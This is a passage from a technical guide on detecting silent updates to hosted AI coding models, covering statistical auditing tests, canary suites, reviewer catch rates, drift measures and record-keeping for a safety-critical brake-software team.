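In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare two sets of answers to the same prompts. For each pair of answers, their test counts the positions where both have the same token. Suppose two answers from last month match at 30 of 50 positions on average, as do two from today, but an answer from last month and one from today match at only 24. The test statistic is then 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. If the model had not changed, answers from different sets would match about as often as answers from the same set, and the statistic would be close to zero.

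The test checks whether chance could produce a value of 12 by shuffling all the answers, splitting them into two new groups and recalculating the value, hundreds of times. If only three in 1,000 shuffles give 12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The changes tested included watermarking, which subtly marks the text as machine-made, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When Gao and colleagues trained a model further on code, its continuations of Wikipedia text changed enough for the test to detect. Prompts unrelated to brakes may therefore reveal a change in a model that writes brake code.

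A provider can quantize a model from the start and never change it. The team checks for this by comparing the endpoint's answers with those from the published weights. It checks for changes over time by comparing current answers with earlier answers from the same endpoint.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares an endpoint with a local copy of the model, so it works only for models with published weights. The researchers send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once and to their local copy 100 times. They then use the copy to score every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely tokens the answer's tokens were. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 local ones. If it serves a damaged copy, its answers tend to contain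 less likely tokens, and their ranks cluster at one end.

Each prompt looks like normal use and appears only once, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognize the test's requests and send them to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that secretly replace the model for only some requests. They averaged the test's power, which is its probability of reporting a change, over every share of replaced requests from 0% to 100%. A test that always reported a change would score 1, and one that reported changes only at its permitted false-alarm rate of 5% would score 0.05.

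| Hidden change | Score of the rank-based test |
|---|---|
| System prompt that disables safety rules | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| 4-bit quantization, everyday prompts | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| 4-bit quantization, programming prompts | 0.14 to 0.59 |
| 8-bit quantization, everyday prompts | 0.05 to 0.13 |

For two of the three models, the test could not distinguish the 8-bit version from the original. Such small differences may hardly affect the code, but failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that the provider is running the original weights. The method also doesn't work for Claude, GPT or Gemini, because customers can't run their own copies. It suits a team that rents a model with downloadable weights from a hosting company.

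Comparing text can also raise alarms over trivial differences. On one commercial endpoint, Gao's test reported a difference every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. Zhu and colleagues found that the provider was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored it, Gao's test reported a difference in only 21% of trials.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

On request, some endpoints list the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position, with the logarithm of each token's probability. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and record this list. They repeat the request, average each token's log probability, and compare the averages from two periods. The test statistic is the average size of the differences, and shuffling the responses between the two periods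 shows how large it would be by chance. Averaging is necessary because other users' requests affect the rounding, so the numbers fluctuate a little even when the model is unchanged.

A one-letter prompt can be enough to detect a change, because further training and similar updates usually affect all the model's weights and therefore its answer to almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved the results by only about one percentage point.

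To measure how small a change such tests can detect, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model with downloadable weights. Some are trained further for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others lose a fraction of their weights, from about a thousandth up to all of them, or have random noise added to every weight. A good test scores an altered version higher than the original. The table shows how often each test did this across five models, where guessing would give 0.5.

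| Test | Correct rankings | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, since the margins of error of these top two tests overlap, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. Every test did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. One LoRA step moved a model's weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary training step.

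TinyChange is a limited guide to coding assistants. Its largest model had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. TinyChange also alters only the weights, so it doesn't show how well a test detects a new system prompt or a routing error.

The main obstacle to log-probability tracking is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 164 (23%) did. Providers can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

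### Why border inputs reveal tiny changes

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) got similar sensitivity from text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer.

A model gives each token a score, and the temperature T determines how strongly the software favours higher scores. If only two tokens matter and d is the gap between their scores, the software picks the first with probability

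1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

At T = 1, a small gap hardly matters, but dividing by T magnifies the gap as T approaches zero. The table shows the effect of an update that shifts the gap by 0.01. Its last column gives the number of answers the team would need before and after the update to detect the shift with 80% power at the 5% level.

| Gap before and after | Temperature | Probability of the first token | Answers needed per version |
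|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0.01 | 1 | 50%, then 50.2% | about 630,000 |
| 0, then 0.01 | 0.01 | 50%, then 73% | 66 |
| 0.10, then 0.11 | 0.01 | 99.995%, then 99.998% | about 590,000 |

The last row shows why a low temperature isn't enough. If one token is clearly more likely than the other, the model produces it nearly every time before and after the update, which hides a shift that would be easy to see if the two were tied.

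Exact ties, which should almost never occur, do occur in practice because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate slightly between requests. To find ties, the researchers send each short candidate prompt three times at the lowest temperature and keep those that get different answers. They then collect 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs. Every later check takes three new answers per input.

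Testing several inputs is more reliable than testing one. If two tokens are still tied, there is a 25% chance that three answers to one input will all be the same, which would look as though the tie had broken. The chance of this happening for all five inputs is about 0.1%.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the border-input method scored 0.9 at ranking pairs correctly, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. When the only change to a model was a single step of further training, the border-input method still scored 0.87.

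Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints for border inputs and found them on 73% to 78%, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for extra reasoning tokens. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token the model produced never reached the user. A team using border inputs also has to search again for each model, because border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to work on another. It may also have to search again on the same endpoint after detecting a change.

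### Checking every day without false alarms

A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% is fine for a single comparison. If the brake team runs it every day for a month and the model doesn't change, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Making each test stricter reduces false alarms, but then a small, lasting change may never trigger an alarm.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects model changes by adding up evidence over time. The system sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Together, these lists form a fingerprint. Every few hours, the system takes a new fingerprint and compares it with the first. It then shuffles the answers between the two fingerprints to calculate a p-value, the probability of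 a difference at least this large if the model has not changed.

The system then converts each p-value to an e-value. An e-value is like the payout on a one-euro bet that the model has changed, at odds that return one euro or less on average if it hasn't. One standard conversion is 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 pays 5 euros and a p-value of 1 pays 0.50 euros. The system stakes each payout on the next bet, which multiplies the e-values together. If the model has not changed and the comparisons are independent, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 euros, no matter how often the team checks it.

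Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would bring the total to 25 and trigger an alarm at that threshold. A p-value of 0.16 is weak evidence on its own, but it multiplies the total by 1.25, so 14 of them in a row would bring the total to about 23. These comparisons are not fully independent because they all use the same first fingerprint. If that fingerprint were unusual, it would distort every later result.

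Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a model they hosted themselves. The first fingerprint after the change was enough to detect a different model family, a newer version, different inference software or 8-bit quantization. A temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. At one fingerprint per hour, the assistant could have been writing code under the new setting for about 18 hours before the system detected the change.

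Using a fixed set of prompts avoids the search for border inputs and requires only the model's text output. But fingerprinting the model hourly this way would take about 7 million requests a year, compared with about 131,000 for border inputs and 8,760 for log-probability tracking.

### What monitoring of commercial endpoints found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, each advertised as serving one of four Llama models from Meta. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Answers from one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the genuine Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed using techniques that can alter the answers. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers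 disclose this in the paper and say that no provider knew of the work before publication.

Two later projects looked for changes over time:

| | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Duration | More than four months | 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes per endpoint and year | 0.86 | about 2.4 |

The rates are hard to compare. The log-probability project used a very high threshold, a jump of at least 12 standard deviations. The border-input project monitored mostly cheap endpoints, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so its rate may not apply to the more expensive models that coding assistants often use.

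Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers found none on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. That is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, even if the endpoints change independently.

Outside confirmation that a model has changed is rare. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the eight border-input alarms matched an entry in Together AI's public log, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger model on 29 January. The provider Parasail, which had moved to other hardware after a machine failed, confirmed an alarm raised by Leshin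 and colleagues. They also found that Kimi K2 was completely stable on its developer's service in November 2025, while at another host nearly every fingerprint triggered an alarm.

### How many runs a quality test needs

None of these alarms shows whether the code got worse. To find out, the team needs a canary suite, a fixed set of programming tasks that it gives the assistant repeatedly and scores automatically. The brake team could take twenty old changes to its controller, have the assistant redo them and run the engineers' own tests on the results.

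The difficulty is the number of runs. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes regression tests for AI agents, gives a formula for it. If the success rate falls from p₁ to p₂, each version needs about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. For a power of 80%, z₂ is 0.84. For a 5% false-alarm rate, z₁ is 1.96 if the test looks for changes in both directions. With a fall from 80% to 77%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337, and n is 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900.

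| Fall in success rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 79 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 |
| 80% to 77% | about 2,900 |
| 80% to 79% | about 25,600 |

A test that looks only for a fall can use 1.64 for z₁, which reduces the 2,900 runs to about 2,300. *AgentAssay* also requires that the observed fall be at least as large as the smallest one the team cares about. This avoids alarms over trivial differences, but it can also miss real falls. If the minimum is three points and the true fall is exactly three points, the observed fall will be below the minimum about half the time, so the power drops to about 50% however many runs the team does. The team should set the minimum lower than the fall it wants to catch.

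A suite of twenty tasks run every night would take four nights to collect 79 runs, so it can reveal a collapse within a week. It would need 147 nights to detect a fall of three points, and the provider might change the model again in that time. Cost can also end the testing early. Chauvin and colleagues report that a programmer who ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Agents' coding tasks usually cost far more than benchmark questions.

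The team can save many runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose the old version alone solves 6.5% of the tasks and the new version alone solves 3.5%. The success rate still falls by three points, but because the versions disagree on only 10% of the tasks, about 870 tasks are enough to detect the drop. If each version got different tasks, chance differences in difficulty would add noise.

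After a silent update, the old version is usually gone. The team can still compare the two versions if it has saved the old result for every task and kept the tests and computer environment the same, so it has to run the suite while nothing seems wrong. Repeating tasks is more useful here than it was for estimating a fault rate, because the team only wants to know whether the assistant's performance on these tasks has changed. The result may not carry over to other work.

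A total score can hide changes that cancel out. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated its measurements on a Claude 4.6 model with a pinned identifier and found that one bias had halved while a related one had stayed the same. The model had also used extended reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in 100% in a later configuration. The test concerned moral questions, but the same could happen with code, for example if an assistant got better at writing new functions and worse at editing existing ones. The brake team should therefore report results for new functions and edits separately, with enough runs of each.

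### What a quiet probe can miss

A cheap probe can detect a change in a model's output, but a canary suite is needed to test whether the code is still as good. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints' answers accounted for about 39% of the variation in the differences between their scores on programming problems. A large shift in wording can leave the code equally good. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the displayed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. An alarm from a cheap probe is therefore a reason to run the more expensive canary suite. The next section covers the other checks the team then has to repeat.

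The assistant can change without setting off an alarm. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, there is an 82% chance that none of 24 independent hourly probes would have reached a wrong server, and averaging the results would have hidden a single odd answer. A probe that sends the letter "x" also won't trigger a classifier that reroutes requests about hacking, so it would miss a change that affects the brake team's security tests.

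Probing the API also does not reveal changes in the harness. The Claude Code faults of spring 2026 did not affect the API, so even hourly probes would have missed them. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) documents the same kind of problem in Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. Some releases solved fewer tasks or worked less efficiently even though they had passed the project's tests. None of those tests, which numbered more than 300, gave the agent representative programming tasks or limited how many tokens it could use.

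The canary suite therefore has to run through the product the engineers use, with the same settings and kind of session. If its results fall while a sensitive API probe shows no change, the most likely cause is a change in the harness. With an open-source agent, the team can confirm this by rerunning the agent's old release with the same model.

### Products that hide the settings

Many coding products expose neither log probabilities nor the temperature setting, which rules out log-probability tracking and makes border inputs unreliable. Even an endpoint that accepts a temperature setting may not apply it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of another substitution test, had to exclude endpoints that ignored the requested temperature before using the rest as honest examples. A team can check whether the setting works by asking for a random word many times at the lowest and highest temperatures. If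 the answers vary equally, the setting probably does nothing.

Model equality testing and fingerprints still work if the team doesn't know the temperature, as long as it stays the same between samples. If the vendor changes the temperature, the team would want an alarm anyway. The team can send short questions through the product's command line from an empty directory, so changes to the team's code don't affect the answers.

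These requests cost more than on a bare API because the harness adds its instructions to each one. If the instructions take 15,000 tokens, one fingerprint of 800 requests uses 12 million input tokens, though the provider may charge less for text it has already processed. The border-input project excluded endpoints where a single-letter prompt came to more than ten input tokens, so its low prices don't apply to products that add such instructions.

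A team that buys access through a reseller can also compare the reseller's service with the developer's official one, if it has access to both. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions about obscure facts at the edge of what the model knows, where models tend to differ. It detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers counted as economically relevant. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. The method is designed to detect a different model, not a small update to the same one.

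Ordinary work also leaves evidence of a change. An AMD director, for example, noticed in session files that Claude Code had begun to edit code before reading it. The brake team could count how many files the assistant opens before its first edit, how often it runs the tests and how many tokens it uses per task. These numbers take almost no effort to collect, but they also shift when the engineers give the assistant different work. Comparing only similar tasks, such as small fixes in the same module, reduces that problem, and the nightly canary tasks avoid it because they never change.

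## Which evidence survives an update, and what must be repeated

When a probe raises an alarm or a provider announces a new version, the brake team must decide how much of its evidence still holds. That depends on whether the evidence is about the merged code, which the update does not change, or about the tool that wrote it.

### Evidence about the code and evidence about the tool

| Evidence | Describes | After the assistant changes |
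|---|---|---|
| Proof that the merged check meets its specification | The code | Holds |
| Engineers' tests of the merged check | The code | Hold |
| Human review of the merged lines | The code | Holds |
| Approval by an AI reviewer | The code | Holds as far as the reviewer was reliable that day |
| Measured fault rate of the assistant | The tool | Lapses until the team has new runs |
| Qualification of the assistant | The tool | Lapses, because it covers one version and configuration |
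| Reviewers' sense of where the assistant goes wrong | The tool | May mislead them |

Evidence about the code holds only if the check was sound to begin with.

The evidence for rating an assistant TCL1, the ISO 26262 level that requires no qualification, partly survives an update. The rating depends on the checks around the assistant, which the update doesn't change. But the team argued that those checks would catch a particular list of errors, and the new version may make others. For example, if the old assistant edited one function at a time and the new one also tidies up neighbouring files, the list needs another entry. The team should therefore review the list, but it doesn't have to retest old code.

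An update also affects decisions based on the assistant's record. Suppose the team stopped asking for a second human reviewer on diagnostics code after the assistant made 300 clean changes. The update doesn't weaken that decision for edits merged before it. Later edits come from a version without a record, so the second reviewer should return until the new version has one.

Merged code can also change its behaviour if it calls a hosted model when it runs. Evaluation scripts at AI developers often do this to grade free-text answers. If the provider updates the grading model, the same script can give the same answers a different score. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two Claude models grade 2,143 security reports, and the two agreed on 96.9% of the verdicts. At that level of agreement, changing the grader could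 move a score by up to about three percentage points, enough to take a result of 52% below a 50% threshold. Developers should save the answers and regrade a sample after each update to the grader.

### Three hundred clean runs and an update after run 200

Suppose the brake team gives the assistant 300 trial tasks and finds no fault in its output. By the 3/n rule, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the fault rate is at most 1%. The team then learns that the assistant was updated after task 200. Only the last 100 tasks tested the current version, so the bound rises to 3%. The first 200 support a bound of 1.5%, but only for the old version, which is no longer available.

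The earlier runs may still count as evidence if the two versions are similar. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists the failure record of similar software among the evidence that Bayesian methods can use. A simple method is to count each old run as a fraction of a new one. If the team counts each as half, it has the equivalent of 200 runs and a bound of 1.5%. But nothing in the data justifies choosing one half over one tenth. If the provider doesn't say what it changed, the cautious choice is to give the old runs no weight.

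Often the team doesn't know when the update happened. Imagine that its last quiet probe came after run 180 and the alarm after run 230. The update probably took effect somewhere in between, although a quiet probe can't rule out an earlier change. The safe assumption depends on the purpose:

- To bound the present fault rate, the team should assume the update came late and count only the 70 runs after the alarm, which gives a bound of 4.2%.
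- To decide which merged changes to look at again, it should assume the update came early and start with those made after run 180.

If the team had no probes and knew only that an update had occurred sometime during the 300 runs, the update could have come just before the last run, leaving the team with no useful bound. Probing more often and logging the model name returned with each answer both narrow the period in which the update could have occurred.

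Frequent updates also limit how much evidence a team can collect on each version. A team that relies on 100 real changes a year and gets an update every six months has at most 50 runs on each version, so its upper bound on the failure rate can't fall below about 6%. Trial tasks with automatic scoring avoid this limit because the team can run 300 of them within days of an update.

### When the AI reviewer gets weaker

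An update can also change how many defects the assistant catches as a reviewer. Suppose a set of changes contains 50 defects and the AI reviewer catches 80% of them, missing 10. If it catches only 60% after an update, it misses 20. The pipeline would not show this drop, because every change would still get a review and the pipeline would still report success.

The team might even welcome the result, because a drop from 40 reported defects to 30 looks like better code. The old reviewer would also have reported 30 if the actual number of defects had fallen from 50 to about 38.

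The 80% and 60% figures are invented, and measured catch rates vary greatly with the task. The strongest reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found only about a third of the known defects in pull requests based on SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 real changes that introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws.

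A change of settings alone may weaken an AI reviewer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches for the web framework Django. The researchers labelled 55 of these patches as wrong, although all 55 had passed the benchmark's original tests. The table shows how many of the wrong patches each model accepted.

| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
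|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Opus would let about 34 of 50 such defects through at low effort, compared with 23 at high effort. It did almost as well at medium effort as at high, so not every lower default would let this many more defects through.

The labels are open to dispute because, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks. Without those 32, the data no longer support a difference for any model. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI review to decide which changes may proceed.

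The harness also affects how many flaws are found. Yang and colleagues kept the model the same and replaced its ordinary harness with one built for security work. OpenAI's security harness found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws, mostly because it reported nothing. Anthropic's found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed, but it cost more to run.

Counting a reviewer's comments would not reveal such changes. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the reviewer flagged a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. The brake team needs a set of known defects from its own history, and should count a defect as caught only if the review explains it correctly. By the sample-size formula for canary suites, about 79 defects per version give an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. With 50 defects, the chance is about 60%. Reviewing the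 same defects before and after the update improves both chances. The set should also include code changes without defects, since a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every defect.

### Which approvals need a second look

The update does not weaken approvals the old reviewer gave. In a set of 1,000 changes with 50 defects, a reviewer that catches 80% of them leaves 10 among about 960 approved changes, or 1%. One that catches 60% leaves 20 among about 970, or 2%. The team should start repeat reviews with changes approved since the last quiet probe, and first with those where no other check could have caught a serious fault. For example, an edit to the code that stores fault records, which only the AI reviewer saw, should come before an edit to the plausibility check that also passed the engineers' bench tests.

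If the provider still offers the old reviewer, and it catches the same defects as before, rerunning it will find 10 of the 20 that escaped. The old reviewer would have missed the other 10 too, so finding them takes a person or a different model.

A better reviewer can justify reviewing older code again, as Anthropic did after the Claude Code caching fault. A team could rerun the review of its most dangerous modules each time it adopts a stronger reviewer. The rerun adds to the evidence for the old code, so the team can do it whenever it has time.

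It is also worth rechecking a sample of the code that human reviewers approved after the update, because they may still have been looking for the old assistant's typical mistakes.

### Why an average can hold while tasks flip

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, applied the idea to language models that providers update behind an API. They had five versions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts, and compared the versions in pairs.

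Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Of the updates that raised average accuracy, 87.9% still made at least one correct answer wrong. On a set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the answers that went from right to wrong were for toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set.

In conventional software, a test that starts to fail usually points to a fault. Ma and colleagues argue that this rule would be unworkable for models because single answers flip too often, and that an overall average hides too much. They propose testing groups of related cases and raising an alarm when a group's score falls by more than a set amount. They would also track the version of each prompt, because one update lowered accuracy by 9.6 percentage points with one prompt and raised it with another.

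Their models are long out of date, and they mostly compared single answers, some of which may have changed by chance. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, removed most of that uncertainty by asking three newer OpenAI models the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation.

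| Update | Questions | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

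Running each question only once would have measured these changes poorly. Across all comparisons, one randomly chosen run per version showed 175 answers going from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and the single runs missed another 115.

The study included no programming tasks, and Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to change, so the percentages don't carry over to a brake controller. Some evidence for code comes from *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), which compared successive versions of small open-weight models on 164 short programming problems. Depending on the update, the old version solved 43 to 125 of the problems, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those.

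Some regressions affect only the format of the answer. When Xu and Wu allowed small format deviations in their scoring, the 3.9-point drop in instruction following almost disappeared. A person would ignore such deviations, but a script that expects a patch in an exact format would fail.

### The drift statistic

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple measure of how much an update changes. Let g(x) be the type of outcome a version gives for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. The drift between versions t and t+1 is

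D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ],

which a team estimates as the share of its test requests whose outcome differs between the two versions. For the brake team, the outcome could simply be whether the engineers' tests pass. Suppose it runs 100 tasks on both versions:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 74 | 6 |
| **Old version fails** | 8 | 12 |

The average rises from 80% to 82%, while the drift is (6 + 8)/100, or 14%. Sheng and Lu use a related measure, the negative flip rate, which is the share of tasks the old version passed that the new version fails. Here it is 6/80, or 7.5%.

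Abbas and colleagues point out that drift is not itself a failure, because some outcomes improve. Drift identifies the requests that someone should inspect, but it does not capture changes that leave the type of outcome the same. For example, two versions could both pass the tests while one sets a worse limit that no test covers.

The formula treats each version's outcome as fixed, but a coding assistant can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an unchanged assistant has a 90% chance of passing each task, two runs will differ on average on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the tasks. The 14% in the example could therefore be due to chance. The team should run the old version twice while it is still available and treat the drift between those runs as the normal level.

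### Contracts, risk categories and gates

A drift of 14% doesn't show whether the team should stop using the assistant. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a way to decide in advance. A team first writes a production contract, a list of measurable rules for the model's behaviour. The provider doesn't sign it. The team then sorts its test prompts into risk categories and scores each category separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contract and blocks the update pending review if any category falls short.

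In their example of an assistant for server software, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, every structured output must have the right format, and no generated code may fail a security check. The brake team's contract could require that the assistant never edit an existing test, never change a limit the request doesn't mention, and always run the module's tests before it finishes.

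The evidence that this works comes from a small manual trial. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 prompts to seven Claude models through the ordinary web interface and ran each prompt three to five times. Database and authentication functions stayed stable, but results for tasks with structured output changed more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked for Python. Most of these comparisons were between different models, so they are better evidence about planned upgrades than about silent updates.

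The researchers saw one possible silent update. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which they took as a sign that the provider's infrastructure had changed. But identical prompts also produced both passes and failures in repeated runs, so chance explains the result at least as well.

Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. A threshold means little unless the number of runs is also stated. With 20 runs, "more than 95%" requires all 20 to pass. An assistant with a true pass rate of 98% would fail to meet this threshold a third of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would meet it 12% of the time.

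A gate can hold back an update only if the team decides when to switch, as with a pinned version. After a silent update, the old version is already gone, so the gate can only stop the team from using the new one.

### What to record with each change

A log of model versions, which lets the team find every edit by a faulty one, is only part of the record it needs. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, say that for any AI output a company should be able to retrieve the model version and configuration, the prompt version, any documents the model received, and the latest test scores. They warn that a company has to design this in from the start. For the brake team, the record could look like this:

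| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Model name requested and model name returned | Spot a redirect, and find every edit by one model |
| Harness version | Find edits made while the harness had a fault |
| Effort, permission mode and other settings | Tell a new default from a new model |
| The request and the version of the team's standing instructions | Repeat the task later |
| The same details for the AI reviewer | Find approvals by a weakened reviewer |
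| The checks that ran, and their results | Show which evidence about the code still holds |
| The latest probe and canary results | Narrow down the date of an update |

Anthropic fixed Claude Code's caching bug in version 2.1.101, so a team that had logged the harness version could search for edits from the affected releases. The team may not learn of such changes from the product's changelog. The blogger arknill searched its 3,285 lines and reports that it mentions neither the caching bug nor the instruction to write less.

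### When to repeat the checks and how to switch

| Trigger | What the team does |
|---|---|
| New model, announced or visible in the logs | Runs the canary suite, the reviewer's known defects and new trial tasks for the fault rate |
| New harness version or default setting | Runs the same tests through the product the engineers use |
| Unexplained probe alarm | Runs the canary suite and looks again at changes since the last quiet probe |
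| New standing instructions from the team | Reruns the tasks that those instructions affect |
| Fault found in merged code | Searches the records for changes by the same configuration, and adds the fault to the test sets |

Badagi and colleagues also recommend running the suite daily and investigating when a score falls by more than 5% within a week. A small suite would trigger that rule too often. With 20 tasks a night and a success rate of 80%, the score could fall by more than five points from the previous week by chance alone as often as one week in seven.

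The team should change one thing at a time. If it rewrites the standing instructions while switching to a new model and the results get worse, nobody will know which change to undo. Badagi and colleagues advise testing the new model with the old prompts first and changing the prompts only when the results are stable.

Providers often roll out a change to a small share of users. That works badly for a team that makes two changes a week, because at a share of 10% the new version would get one task every five weeks. The brake team would learn faster from old tasks:

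1. It runs the new version on the canary suite and compares the results task by task with those of the old one.
2. It gives current requests to both versions for a few weeks, but merges only the old version's code.
3. It uses the new version for documentation and diagnostics.
4. It allows the new version to work on the brake directory, with all checks in place.

Before the first step, the team should decide what would make it go back. One broken contract rule in the brake directory could be enough, since the delay would do little harm. For a fall in the average score, the team needs a threshold that accounts for the number of runs.

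A team that stops using an updated model needs a fallback, and the old pinned version is the natural choice while it exists. A different model is a fallback only if the team has tested it recently. Sheng and Lu suggest using the old model for individual requests on which the new one seems likely to fail. However, none of the warning signs of failure they tested worked for every task and update, and calculating them requires access to both models' internal values, which commercial providers don't offer. Because providers can withdraw models, the team also needs engineers who can still write the code themselves.

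### What pinning costs

Pinning a model version gives the team time, but only until the provider retires it. Badagi and colleagues, at the consultancy Thoughtworks, say this happens within 12 to 18 months of general release. If the team waits three months for others to find the early faults and spends one month on its own tests, it can use the version for 8 to 14 months. It then has to repeat the work, about once a year, on a date the provider chooses.

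Pinning also preserves faults. A team that had pinned Claude Code to a release with the caching bug would have kept the bug after Anthropic fixed it. Pinning preserves security holes in the harness too, so the team has to read the notes for releases it doesn't install.

Skipping versions can save work, however. In Xu and Wu's data, 13.2% of the knowledge questions changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and another 12.0% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Moving directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol changed only 15.6%, because some changes cancelled out or affected the same questions. A team that followed every release would have had more flipped outcomes to inspect than one that waited for GPT-5.6 Sol.

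A model with downloadable weights on the team's own servers has no retirement date, and the team can rerun the old version years later, which makes every comparison easier. For some tasks, the team doesn't have to accept a much weaker model, since the open-weight GLM 5.3 was statistically tied with the best commercial models in the security reviews by Yang and colleagues. But the team has to buy and run the hardware, and it has to look for faults itself, such as the compiler bug that corrupted some of Claude's answers in 2025. It also has to test each new graphics driver or release of the inference software as it would any other update, though it knows when these updates happen.

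### What contracts and the law require

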